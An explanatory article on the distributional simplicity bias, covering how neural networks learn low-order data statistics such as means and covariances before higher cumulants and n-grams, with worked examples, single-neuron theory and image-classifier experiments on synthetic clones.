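# How neural networks learn data statistics of increasing order, and whether this explains the stages of training

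## What a data statistic of a given order is

The distributional simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to use simple statistics of their training data earlier in training than complicated ones. An image classifier first relies on little more than the average image of each class, then learns how pairs of pixels vary together, and later learns patterns that involve many pixels. A language model first learns how often each word occurs, then which word tends to follow which. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2023) named the tendency and stated it as a conjecture about classification. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to text.

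A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts with random weights and changes them in many small steps. The loss measures how bad the network's predictions are on a handful of examples, and each step nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Researchers save copies of the network, called checkpoints, during training and can test each one separately.

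Checkpoints from a single run often look as if training happened in stages, with the network changing in one way for a while and then in another. An appealing explanation is that the network learns one more order of statistics in each stage. Testing this requires a definition of order that works for both pixels and words, and some care about what else can differ between two statistics of the same order.

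### Moments and cumulants

An image is a list of numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, one per pixel. A moment is the average, over the dataset, of a product of one or more of these numbers. E[x₁], the average brightness of the first pixel, is a first-order moment, E[x₁x₂] is second-order, and E[x₁x₂x₃] is third-order. The order of a statistic is the number of variables whose joint behaviour it describes.

Moments of high order partly repeat the information in lower ones. Two pixels that are both bright on average have a large E[x₁x₂] even if they vary independently. A cumulant is what remains of a moment after subtracting everything that the lower orders imply. At second order this is the covariance, E[x₁x₂] − E[x₁]E[x₂]. At third order the subtraction is longer:

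E[x₁x₂x₃] − E[x₁]E[x₂x₃] − E[x₂]E[x₁x₃] − E[x₃]E[x₁x₂] + 2E[x₁]E[x₂]E[x₃]

The third-order cumulant is zero whenever one of the three variables is independent of the other two. When people talk about a network learning higher-order statistics, they usually mean the cumulants, since the rest of each higher-order moment follows from lower-order statistics the network has already learned.

The Gaussian distribution, the bell curve in many dimensions, has no cumulants above the second order. Sampling from a Gaussian can therefore produce artificial images with the right means and covariances but no higher-order cumulants. This method can't be extended to higher orders, because no distribution has cumulants that run up to order three, or to any other finite order above two, and then vanish. Refinetti and colleagues ran into this problem when they built their test data.

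They wanted clones: synthetic datasets that reproduce the statistics of a real one only up to a chosen order or degree of accuracy. For clones beyond second order they turned to generative networks that imitate real images more and more closely. Belrose and colleagues used maximum-entropy data instead, meaning data sampled from the most random distribution that still has a given set of statistics. (With the mean and covariance as the only constraints, that distribution is the Gaussian again.)

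Data can have structure that second-order statistics don't reveal. Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, use an artificial dataset built to show this. Along one direction, each data point is shifted a fixed amount forwards or backwards depending on a coin toss, and the noise is reduced just enough to keep the total variance at one. Every other direction also has variance one, so the covariance matrix doesn't distinguish this direction from the rest. Because the coin toss is symmetric, the third cumulant is also zero along this direction, and the fourth is the first statistic that distinguishes it.

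A moment can use the same variable twice, as in E[x₁²], which textbooks count as second order although it involves only one pixel. This hardly matters for images, because in high dimensions almost all moments above the first order involve different pixels. It matters more that the number of statistics grows quickly with order. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels is a list of 12,288 numbers. The covariance matrix of such images has about 150 million entries, and Belrose and colleagues estimate that a full table of their third-order statistics would take nearly eight terabytes to store.

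### N-grams and the loss they allow

Language models process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, called a unigram, bigram or trigram when n is 1, 2 or 3. An n-gram model predicts the next token from the previous n − 1 tokens, using only counts from a corpus. A unigram model's prediction is therefore the overall token frequencies, whatever the context. A bigram model's prediction is the frequencies of the tokens that followed the current token in the corpus.

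The usual loss for such predictions is the cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Base-2 logarithms give the loss in bits. A prediction that gave the right token probability 0.9 has a loss of 0.15 bits, and one that gave it 0.1 has a loss of 3.32 bits. Even a perfect model has some loss, because text is not fully predictable. This minimum is the entropy of the next token given the context. The rest of a model's loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true distribution and the model's, which is zero only when the two agree.

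The unavoidable part shrinks as the context grows. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, write Hₙ for the entropy of the next token given the n tokens before it. No model of any architecture can get below Hₙ with n tokens of context. (Their n counts only the context, so H₁ is the limit for a bigram model.)

A language with two letters, A and B, illustrates this. The next letter is A with probability 0.9 after an A and 0.3 after a B. A sequence in which the next symbol depends only on a fixed number of previous ones is a Markov chain. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) proves that the contexts of any n-gram model form such a chain, and that their long-run frequencies settle on a single set of values if every context can eventually lead to every other and the chain does not cycle with a fixed period.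 Here the long-run frequency a of the letter A must satisfy a = 0.9a + 0.3(1 − a), which gives a = 0.75.

Guessing 50/50 gives a loss of 1 bit per letter. A model with the unigram frequencies has a loss of −0.75 log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 log₂ 0.25 = 0.811 bits. A model with the bigram frequencies has a loss of 0.469 bits after an A and 0.881 after a B, and since A comes before three quarters of all letters, the average is 0.572. No model can have a lower average loss, because the next letter depends only on the current one. The KL divergence of the unigram model is the difference between its loss and this minimum, 0.239 bits, which is the most that a network that has learned only the unigram frequencies can still reduce its loss.

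The cumulant can be calculated from the same numbers. The pair AA makes up 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675 of all adjacent pairs. If neighbouring letters were independent, it would make up 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. The difference, 0.1125, is the covariance between "this letter is A" and "the next letter is A".

This literature uses "order" in two ways, which causes confusion. A Markov chain has order k if its next token depends on the previous k tokens, and *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) uses the term this way. The chain's transition frequencies involve k + 1 tokens, so they are statistics of order k + 1. The two-letter language, for example, is a first-order chain with second-order statistics.

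### Token frequencies as moments

Belrose and colleagues proved that how often B follows A and how two pixels covary are the same sort of question. The link is one-hot encoding, which turns each token into a vector of numbers with one slot per vocabulary item, with a 1 in that token's slot and 0 in the others. In the two-letter language, A becomes (1, 0), B becomes (0, 1), and BAA becomes (0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0).

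The second slot holds a 1 when the first letter is B, and the fifth slot holds a 1 when the third letter is A. The product of the two slots is 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The average of that product is a second-order moment, and it equals the probability that the first letter is B and the third is A. In the chain above, an A comes two places after a B with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.48, so the moment is 0.25 × 0.48 = 0.12.

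The same reasoning works for any choice of slots, because multiplying zeros and ones amounts to a logical "and", and averaging the result gives a probability. Raising 0 or 1 to a power changes nothing, so the complication about using a variable twice doesn't arise for text. In general, every moment of one-hot encoded text equals an n-gram statistic, and vice versa (the paper's Theorem 2.1).

The theorem relies on defining an n-gram statistic broadly, as the probability that certain tokens occur together at certain positions, adjacent or not. N-grams with gaps, such as "the ___ dog" or the B in first place with the A in third, are called skip-grams.

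The first layer of a language model multiplies each one-hot vector by an embedding matrix, which turns the token into a shorter vector of learned numbers. By Theorem 2.2, if two distributions over text have the same n-gram statistics up to order k, then their embeddings have the same moments up to order k for any embedding matrix. This is because embedding is linear, so any product of k embedding coordinates expands into a weighted sum of products of at most k one-hot coordinates, whose averages agree by assumption. The converse can fail, because a matrix that maps two tokens to the same vector erases any difference between their frequencies.

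Experiments match the theorem only loosely. Belrose and colleagues left skip-grams out of their language-model tests because storing them would have taken too much memory. The sequences they sampled were 2,049 tokens long, so each contained about 2.1 million pairs of positions, of which only 2,048 were adjacent. Text generated from bigram frequencies therefore matches the real corpus's second-order statistics for adjacent tokens, but generally not for tokens farther apart.

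### Order and range

The range of a statistic is how far apart its variables are in the input, and it can vary independently of the order. For example, a trigram and a pair of tokens two places apart have the same range, but the trigram has order three and the pair has order two.

A chain of zeros and ones shows the difference. Each new bit is the exclusive or (XOR) of the previous two, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal, except that the result flips with probability 0.1. Zeros and ones are equally common, so unigrams alone give a loss of 1 bit. Bigrams give the same loss, because when only the previous bit is known, the one before it is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. When both previous bits are known, the next one can be predicted correctly with probability 0.9, and the loss drops to 0.469 bits.

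Ordinary n-gram counts reveal this structure only from third order up, but pairs of bits three places apart also reveal it. Without any flips, a chain that starts 1 1 continues 1 1 0 1 1 0 1 1 0, repeating every three bits. Flips occasionally break this pattern, but a bit still matches the one three places back when neither it nor the bit before it was flipped, or when both were. This has probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A predictor that uses only that one earlier bit can reduce the loss to 0.680 bits.

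| What the predictor uses | Order | Range | Loss on the two-letter chain (bits) | Loss on the XOR chain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (50/50 guess) | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| Unigram frequencies | 1 | – | 0.811 | 1 |
| The token one place back | 2 | 1 | 0.572 | 1 |
| The token two places back | 2 | 2 | 0.725 | 1 |
| The token three places back | 2 | 3 | 0.780 | 0.680 |
| The two previous tokens | 3 | 2 | 0.572 | 0.469 |

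In the two-letter chain, a pair becomes less informative as the gap widens. In the XOR chain, pairs at ranges one and two are uninformative, but pairs at range three are informative. These facts can also be stated in terms of cumulants. With the bits recoded as +1 and −1, the means and the covariances at ranges one and two are zero, the third cumulant of three consecutive bits is 0.8, and the covariance at range three is 0.64.

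A small change to the recipe makes the structure purely third order. The first two bits are coin tosses, and the third is their XOR, flipped with the same probability as before. Each later group of three is generated the same way with fresh tosses. Any two bits in the sequence are independent, however far apart they are, and the third bit of each group can be predicted better than chance only from the other two together.

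Real text has second-order structure at very long range. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured the mutual information between pairs of characters (the number of bits one character reveals about the other) in a filtered web crawl and in English Wikipedia. The strong part decays within five to ten characters, but a small remainder extends to separations of thousands of characters. They caution that correlations can reach further than direct dependence. In the two-letter chain, for example, letters three places apart are correlated although only neighbours influence each other.

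Mutual information between two tokens is a second-order statistic however far apart they are. In the entropy Hₙ, order and range grow together, because a longer context contains both more tokens and more distant ones. Cagnetta and colleagues measure the covariance of token pairs at separation n separately from the entropy given n tokens. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024) controls order directly, using clones of a text that keep only the interactions among up to a set number of tokens. Without some such control, better use of long contexts could mean that a model has learned statistics of higher order, longer range or both.

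### Statistics in the weights and statistics in the context

A language model can store a token's frequency in its weights, as an average over the training corpus, or compute it from the text in its context. A frequency computed from the context is an in-context statistic.

Suppose a model has trained on the two-letter chain and receives the string AABAABA. Its stored statistics give the probability of another A as 0.75 by unigrams and 0.9 by bigrams. Five of the string's seven letters are A, so the in-context unigram estimate is 0.71. The four earlier As were followed twice by A and twice by B, so the in-context bigram estimate is 0.5. The stored bigram is the better guide if the string came from the usual chain. If it came from a source with different statistics, the counts from the string may well be better, increasingly so as the string gets longer.

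*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) shows that a transformer with only two attention layers can count bigrams in its context. Transformers are the type of network behind current language models, and their attention layers let each position draw on earlier ones. A transformer can also combine the two sources. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) derives an output for a two-layer transformer that depends on both stored bigram probabilities and the frequency of token patterns in the context.

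Networks can also learn statistics of the same order at different times, so order alone does not always predict when a statistic is learned. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) trained a simplified two-layer transformer on sequences that mixed global bigrams, which were the same in every sequence, with bigrams specific to each sequence. Both are second-order statistics, but the network learned the global bigrams quickly and was slower to develop the mechanism for the in-context ones. That mechanism is an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it.

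More recent work treats the two distinctions as separate axes. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained transformers on a finite set of Markov chains and found four regimes, which differ in whether the network memorised the training chains or generalised beyond them, and in whether it used one-token or two-token statistics. Memorising and generalising do not correspond exactly to stored and in-context statistics, since a network that has memorised several chains may still have to infer from the context which chain produced it.

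### What the conjecture claims

Refinetti and colleagues conjecture that a model with adjustable parameters, trained by SGD on a classification task, will tell its inputs apart "using increasingly higher-order input statistics as training progresses".

To test whether a network uses statistics only up to order k, we can remove all higher-order statistics from the data, which should not harm its performance if it does. Belrose and colleagues add a second requirement, that when images of one class are given the low-order statistics of another, the network should assign them to that other class.

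The conjecture specifies the sequence in which a network learns statistics of different orders, but not how long each order takes or whether one is complete before the next begins. It also makes no claim about range. It was stated only for classification, though Bardone and colleagues have since found the same sequence in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The reason to expect such a sequence is that high-order terms contribute little to the loss when training starts.

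The distributional simplicity bias sounds similar to two better-known ideas. One is spectral bias, the tendency of networks to fit the slowly varying components of a target function before the rapidly varying ones. The other is the broader claim that networks learn simple functions, such as linear ones, first. Both describe the function the network computes, whereas the distributional simplicity bias describes which properties of the data the network uses. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat it and spectral bias as related ideas, neither of which is a straightforward generalisation of the other. Refinetti and colleagues analysed a single-neuron classifier that shows the difference. Its decision boundary remained a straight line throughout training, so the function never became more complex, but the direction of that line depended at first on the class means alone, then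 on the covariances too, and finally on higher cumulants.

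## Why gradient descent uses low-order statistics first

The gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. At the start of training, it already contains statistics of every order, but the high-order ones are multiplied by quantities that are still small. Researchers have derived this step by step for a single neuron and argued for it less rigorously in general networks. For a few artificial datasets, they have also proved how many training examples it takes to learn statistics of each order.

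### A single neuron

The 2023 calculation by Refinetti and colleagues concerns a perceptron, a single neuron that separates two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs, λ = w·x (up to a constant scaling), and passes the result through an S-shaped activation function σ. With the squared loss, the average change in the weight wᵢ during a small step is proportional to

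−E[(σ(λ) − y) σ′(λ) xᵢ].

Following this average in infinitely small steps, without the randomness of SGD, is called gradient flow.

We then write the activation as a power series in λ. Since λ is a sum of inputs times weights, a term with λᵏ multiplies xᵢ by k further inputs and k weights, so its average depends on moments of order k + 1. Cutting the series off early gives a simpler training rule that depends only on low-order moments, and we can work out which weights each such rule leads to.

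If we keep only the constant term, the update is proportional to E[y xᵢ], which is half the difference between the two class means. The weights keep growing, but their direction converges to that of the mean difference, m.

The term linear in λ adds the second moments E[xᵢxⱼ], taken over both classes together. These moments ignore the labels, but they still help to separate the classes because their matrix includes the covariance within each class, Σ. The rest of the matrix is built from the products mᵢmⱼ. Multiplying any weight vector by this second part gives a multiple of m, so it affects only the length of the solution. The direction is then w ∝ Σ⁻¹m. This is Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard classifier that gives less weight to directions in which each class is widely spread.

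For example, suppose two equally common Gaussian classes have means (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Within each class, the coordinates are independent, with variance 4 for the first and 1 for the second. The mean-difference classifier adds the two coordinates and checks the sign. In the positive class, this sum has mean 2 and variance 5, so the classifier is correct with probability Φ(2/√5) = 81.4%, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. Fisher's discriminant divides each component of the mean difference by that coordinate's variance, which gives weights proportional to (1/4, 1). The weighted sum has mean 1.25 and variance 1.25, so the accuracy rises to Φ(√1.25) = 86.8%.

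Gradient descent moves from one classifier to the other. For a linear neuron, which outputs λ itself, a step of size 0.1 along the average gradient changes w to w + 0.1(b − Aw). Here b = (1, 1) contains the averages E[y xᵢ], and A is the matrix of second moments, with rows (5, 1) and (1, 2). Starting from zero weights gives:

| Steps | Weights | Second weight ÷ first | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
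| 1 | (0.100, 0.100) | 1.0 | 81.4% |
| 2 | (0.140, 0.170) | 1.2 | 82.8% |
| 5 | (0.151, 0.294) | 2.0 | 85.5% |
| 10 | (0.129, 0.386) | 3.0 | 86.6% |
| Limit | (0.111, 0.444) | 4.0 | 86.8% |

The first step depends only on the class means (b), because the second moments (A) multiply weights that are still zero. A affects the later steps, once the weights are nonzero. If the initial weights are random, A affects the first step too, but only by multiplying weights that are unrelated to the classes. The change from one classifier to the other is gradual, with no plateau.

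Both classes in this example are Gaussian with the same covariance, so no classifier can do better than 86.8%. Refinetti and colleagues instead used data whose first two inputs fall uniformly inside one of two rectangles, depending on the class, and whose other inputs are all noise. A straight line can separate the rectangles perfectly, but Fisher's discriminant gives a different line. The λ² term brings in third moments but changes nothing, because a rectangle is symmetric about its centre and so its third cumulants are zero. The λ³ term brings in fourth moments, and the within-class fourth cumulant they contain turns the weights towards the separating line. This part of the calculation assumes that each class is only weakly non-Gaussian. The cumulant is essential, because putting the raw fourth moment into the same formula gives a correction in the wrong direction.

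These calculations show where each shortened rule ends up, but they don't prove that the full neuron passes through those solutions in turn. The evidence that it does comes from simulations. When a perceptron was trained on the rectangles with SGD, it first aligned with the mean difference, then turned towards Fisher's discriminant, and finally approached the perfect line. Perceptrons trained on Gaussian clones initially had the same test error on the rectangles as the one trained on the rectangles themselves. Those trained on the clone with only the right means stopped matching it first, followed by those trained on the clone with the right means and covariances.

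Limiting the number of examples had a similar effect to limiting the training time. With a small fixed sample, a perceptron trained on the rectangles did no better than one trained on their Gaussian clone.

### Expanding the loss

Refinetti and colleagues note that their gradient-flow analysis doesn't readily extend even to two-layer networks. Belrose and colleagues (2024) give a more general but less precise argument. They expand the loss in terms of the input, an approach that doesn't depend on the network's internal workings.

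For fixed weights, the loss L(x) is a function of the input x. We can write it as a Taylor series around the mean input μ and average over the data. With a single input variable, this gives

E[L(x)] = L(μ) + (L″(μ)/2!) E[(x − μ)²] + (L‴(μ)/3!) E[(x − μ)³] + …

The first-derivative term vanishes because the average deviation from the mean is zero. With many inputs, the sum contains each central moment of the data (a moment computed after subtracting the means) multiplied by a derivative of the loss. If the terms up to order k account for nearly all of the loss, the network is insensitive to statistics above order k. The expansion requires a smooth loss. The common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has a kink, but smooth functions can approximate it as closely as we like.

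For example, let x be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let L(x) = exp(s(x − ½)), where s is the strength of the network's response to the input. The k-th derivative at the mean is sᵏ, and the second and fourth central moments are 1/4 and 1/16. (With one input, every moment reuses the same variable, but the arithmetic is the same.)

| Response strength s | Second-order term | Fourth-order term |
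|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 12.5 | 26 |

Belrose and colleagues argue that an untrained network resembles the first row. If all inputs lie between 0 and 1, moments get smaller as the order rises, and the researchers expect this to roughly cancel the growth in the number of moments. The factorials in the denominators then make the high-order terms very small.

The argument assumes that the higher derivatives of the loss are "reasonably well-behaved" at initialisation. For products of different pixels, dividing by the factorial just counts each combination once instead of in every possible order. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 pixel values, which still form about a thousand times as many triples as pairs. Multiplying by one more pixel value between 0 and 1 generally doesn't shrink the terms enough to offset their greater number, so for the argument to hold,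 the derivatives must also shrink as the order rises. That is plausible for small random weights, but the paper doesn't prove it.

During training, the derivatives become correlated with the corresponding moments, so the high-order terms can grow. Belrose and colleagues write that it seems "natural to suppose" that they grow in roughly increasing order. They add that the low-order terms account for most of the loss at the start, so gradient descent plausibly reduces them first. Both arguments are heuristic. The expansion allows a fourth-order term to overtake a second-order one, as happens in the last row of the table.

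### How many examples each order takes

A more precise approach is to count the examples a learner needs before it can use a statistic. In online SGD, each step uses a new example, so the number of examples equals the number of steps. A network therefore learns a statistic later if it needs more examples to learn it.

*Learning from higher-order correlations, efficiently* (Székely, Bardone and colleagues, 2023) studies this with the task of telling apart two classes of d-dimensional inputs. One class is Gaussian noise. The other resembles the coin-toss dataset from the previous section, and differs from the noise only along one hidden direction and only in cumulants of order four and above.

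With unlimited computing time, a learner could test every candidate direction and would need roughly d examples, up to a constant factor. Algorithms whose running time grows only polynomially with d seem to need about d² examples. This estimate relies on the low-degree conjecture, under which all polynomial-time algorithms fail on such a task if low-degree polynomials do. The conjecture is consistent with known results on many benchmark problems, but nobody has proved it in general. When the hidden direction is visible in the covariance, however, about d examples are enough.

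In experiments, two-layer networks learned the cumulant task with about d² examples, while random-feature models, whose first layer keeps its random initial weights, still did no better than guessing. Training the first layer therefore makes high-order statistics much easier to learn.

Building on earlier results about online SGD, Bardone and Goldt (2024) showed in *Sliding Down the Stairs* that a single neuron trained this way takes longer still. They track the overlap α between the neuron's weight vector and the hidden direction, both of length one, so α = 1 means perfect alignment. A random start gives an overlap of only about 1/√d, because random directions in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The neuron has found the direction once α reaches a value that doesn't depend on d. The time before this, called the search phase, often takes up most of training.

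If the hidden direction is visible in the covariance, the overlap α initially grows at a rate proportional to α. If it is visible only from the fourth cumulant upwards, the initial rate is proportional to α³. With d = 10,000, α starts at about 0.01, so the two rates are about 0.01 and 0.000001 (setting the constants to one). Solving the two equations shows that α reaches 0.5 after 3.9 units of time in the first case and after about 5,000 in the second.

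The randomness of SGD widens this gap, because a weaker signal requires smaller steps to stand out from the noise. The neuron needs about d log² d examples to find the covariance direction and, with small steps, at least on the order of d³ to find the cumulant direction.

| Learner | Direction visible in the covariance | Direction visible only from the fourth cumulant up |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited computation | about d | about d |
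| Polynomial-time algorithms | about d | about d² (if the conjecture holds) |
| Two-layer network, in experiments | about d | about d² |
| Random features, in experiments | about d² | more than d² |
| Single neuron, online SGD | about d log² d | about d³ |

The table leaves out constant factors, so it shows only how the requirements grow with d. The first four rows are about telling the classes apart, and the last is about finding the hidden direction.

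### Why real data are easier

These results predict that networks take much longer to start using higher-order statistics than they do in practice. Bardone and Goldt trained a two-layer network on 128-dimensional data whose two classes differed in their means, in their variance along a direction u, and in their fourth cumulant along another direction v. The network learned the three differences in that order, with long plateaus in between, and took more than a million steps to start using the cumulant. When they trained the same kind of network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, it went from Gaussian to non-Gaussian statistics quickly and without a plateau.

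Bardone and Goldt traced the difference to how the artificial data were built. One random number, or latent variable, sets how far each input lies along u, and another sets which way the input is shifted along v. In the first experiment these two numbers were independent. They then made the second number the sign of the first, so that an input lying forwards along u was also shifted forwards along v. The plateaus disappeared, and the network began to use the cumulant after about 10,000 steps. According to their analysis, learning speeds up in this way only if the latent variables are correlated, and making u and v point in similar directions does not have the same effect.

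The correlation adds a term proportional to the overlap with u to the growth equation for the overlap with v. Suppose d = 10,000 as before and this coupling is a tenth as strong as the growth rate of the overlap with u. By the time the overlap with u reaches 0.5, the overlap with v has risen from 0.01 to about 0.06. Without the coupling, it would have barely moved.

For a single neuron, Bardone and Goldt proved that about d log² d examples are then enough to find both directions. The correlation can be weak, as long as it is positive and doesn't shrink as d grows. The proof also requires the neuron's initial overlaps with u and v to have the same sign, which happens in half of random starts. If the signs differ, the correlation pushes both overlaps towards zero. Wide networks probably avoid this problem because some neurons start with matching signs.

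Correlating the latent variables partly reveals the hidden direction in the covariance matrix, which now contains a term linking u and v. To check whether this explains the whole effect, Bardone and Goldt tested the trained network on Gaussian data with the same means and covariances. The losses on the two datasets separated after about 10,000 steps, so by then the network was using information that the covariance doesn't contain. They suggest that the covariance first turns some neurons partly towards v, which makes learning from the cumulant much faster.

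In this model, training has long plateaus with clear boundaries when the signals at different orders are unrelated. When the signals are correlated, the network still learns the lower order first, but the transition is smooth.

Natural images also have an uneven frequency spectrum, which helps. An image is a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). If the statistics are the same everywhere in the image, the amplitudes determine the pairwise correlations between pixels, while the phases affect only higher-order statistics, including those that make up edges. In *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) trained a two-layer network to distinguish small patches of cotton from patches of lace, then tested it during training on both the original patches and patches whose phases had been swapped between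 the two classes. The network initially did about equally well on both sets, so it was relying on amplitudes. Later it did worse on the swapped patches than on the originals, as it began to use phases.

Ricci and colleagues then analysed a simplified task in which only the phases distinguish the classes. If all frequencies are equally strong, a single neuron needs more than about N³ training steps to learn the task, where N is the number of pixels. In natural images, low frequencies are much stronger than high ones, following a power law. With this kind of spectrum, the number of steps can be nearly proportional to N, even though the spectrum is the same in both classes. Much of the earlier theory had assumed roughly equal variance in every direction, which probably made high-order statistics look harder to learn than they are in real images.

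### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to predict the noise added to real images. To find out which statistics such a model uses at each point in training, Bardone and colleagues trained a U-Net, an image-processing network, on greyscale CIFAR-10 images. During training they measured its loss on real test images and on two Gaussian clones, one matching the mean of the real images and the other matching both their mean and covariance.

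At the start of training, the loss was the same on all three sets. For about the first thousand steps, the network denoised the second clone as well as it denoised real images. After that, its loss was lower on the real images, so it had started to use structure that the clone lacks. A network trained on photographs of faces went through the same sequence.

To explain this, they analysed a denoiser with a single neuron, which computes −x − σ(w·x)w from a noisy input x. The data again have a direction u that is visible in the covariance and a direction v that is visible only from the fourth cumulant upwards. The number of examples needed to learn a direction depends on what they call the diffusion information exponent, k. This is the lowest order at which the data differ from Gaussian noise along that direction and the loss and activation function together can use the difference. The direction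 u has k = 2, so the neuron needs about d log² d examples to learn it. For k of 3 or more, it needs about dᵏ⁻¹, up to logarithmic factors. The direction v has k = 4, so it takes about d³ examples if the latent variables are independent. If they are positively correlated and the initial signs match, v also needs only about d log² d. These results are nearly the same as those for classification.

In the U-Net experiment, a thousand steps with batches of 100 used about 100,000 noisy images. A greyscale CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so d² is about a million and d³ about a billion. The network therefore started using higher-order statistics far earlier than the d³ result suggests, even allowing for unknown constants. Bardone and colleagues acknowledge that a d² requirement wouldn't fully account for this either. Correlated latent variables are a plausible explanation, but the experiment doesn't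 test for them directly.

The proofs also rely on rescaling the weight vector to length one after every step. Without rescaling, a single neuron with any of many common activation functions never learns the cumulant direction, because its weights stay trapped near zero. This happens even with the activation function that would make the ideal denoiser possible. In simulations without rescaling, a network with one neuron stayed trapped, but a network with 100 neurons escaped.

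### Limits of the theory

The main proofs are about single neurons and data with only one or two special directions. Bardone and Goldt's equations also apply only to the search phase. Once the overlaps are large, infinitely many terms of the expansion matter, so the equations don't describe how the network learns from a direction after finding it.

The learning sequence depends on the activation function as well as the data, because a neuron can use a statistic early in training only if its activation responds to statistics of that order. Bardone and Goldt assume an activation that responds to both the second and the fourth order, and they note that other activations could behave differently.

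Biderman and colleagues suggest that networks may instead be biased towards patterns that occur often in the data, and that low-order statistics happen to describe the most common patterns. Frequency can't be the whole explanation in the artificial datasets above, because the signals along u and v are present in every example of their class, yet a network can take vastly longer to learn one than the other. The two explanations are hard to separate in text. A three-word phrase can't occur more often than the two-word phrases it contains, so a network that learned frequent patterns first would also tend to learn low-order statistics first.

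None of these results predicts how many steps a deep transformer needs to learn statistics of each order. Theorists have derived similar sequences for simplified attention layers. They have also shown that, in small transformers trained on Markov chains, the gradient nearly vanishes at solutions based on shorter n-grams, which can slow training there. For full-size language models, researchers have to measure the timing experimentally.

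## Evidence from image classifiers

Most tests of the distributional simplicity bias in image classifiers use small images, because computing their means and covariances and building new images that match them take little computation. Refinetti and colleagues trained networks on clones of a dataset and tested them on the real images. Belrose and colleagues trained networks on real images, then tested them on artificial images and on real images they had edited.

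Networks seem to go through an even earlier phase in which they ignore the image. Rubruck and Bauer (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, found that networks begin by predicting the overall label frequencies for every input. If 70% of the training images showed cats, such a network would give every image a 70% probability of being a cat. They proved this for deep linear networks and observed it in convolutional networks (which apply the same small filters all over an image) on tasks built from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The ten classes of CIFAR-10 are equally common, so a network in this phase would have 10% accuracy on the standard task.

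### Training on clones

In a 2023 experiment, Refinetti and colleagues trained a ResNet18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, on CIFAR-10. They also trained copies with the same initial weights on three clones of CIFAR-10, and tested all four networks on real images throughout training. As long as a network trained on a clone performs as well as the one trained on CIFAR-10, the latter has not yet benefited from whatever the clone lacks.

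The simplest clone was a Gaussian mixture with one Gaussian for each class, fitted to the mean and covariance of that class. The next clone came from generative adversarial networks, one trained for each class, in which a generator learns to make images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. With the original training method, the images looked good but had the wrong covariance, and sometimes even the wrong mean. A variant called the Wasserstein GAN (WGAN) solved this. The last clone, cifar5m, was an existing dataset of images generated by a diffusion model and labelled by another classifier.

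| Training set | What it reproduces | Accuracy on real images matches normal training for |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | Mean and covariance of each class | about 50 steps |
| WGAN | Mean, covariance and some higher-order structure | about 1,000 steps |
| cifar5m | The same, with more realistic images | about 2,000 steps |

Each step used 128 images, so the network began to benefit from non-Gaussian structure after seeing about 6,400 of them, an eighth of the training set. Even 2,000 steps amount to only about five passes through the data, out of 200 in the full training run.

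Only the 50-step mark corresponds to a definite order. The Gaussian mixture has essentially no cumulants above second order (apart from a small distortion from cutting off pixel values at 0 and 255), but the other two clones have cumulants of every order, and Refinetti and colleagues ranked them by realism. A classifier with 94% accuracy on real CIFAR-10 images had 80% on the WGAN images. For cifar5m, they cite a test in the other direction, where a ResNet18 trained on the clone reached 89% on real images, compared with 95% after normal training. The marks at 1,000 and 2,000 steps therefore show that the network comes to depend on increasingly fine detail, but not that it learned third-order statistics before fourth-order ones. A network that gradually learned all the higher orders together could produce the same curves.

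Networks trained on the WGAN and cifar5m clones kept similar accuracies long after leaving the Gaussian stage, although the two sets of images presumably differ already in their third or fourth cumulants. If the networks had used those cumulants in full as soon as they left that stage, their accuracies should have diverged soon afterwards. Refinetti and colleagues suggest that the network at first uses only part of each cumulant, perhaps its few strongest directions.

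Another way to improve on one Gaussian per class is to model the several clusters within a class. To test this, researchers merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups and made two clones, one with a single Gaussian per group and one with a Gaussian for each original class. LeNet, a small convolutional network, matched normal training for the same number of steps on both clones. Modelling the clusters did help in the long run, but the network didn't learn them first.

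The same sequence appeared in LeNet on the full task, in a two-layer network, in the much deeper DenseNet121 and in a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and processes them with attention instead of convolutions. But how useful a clone was for training depended on the architecture. The two-layer network classified real images better after training on the Gaussian mixture than after training on the more realistic WGAN images, while LeNet did better after training on the WGAN images.

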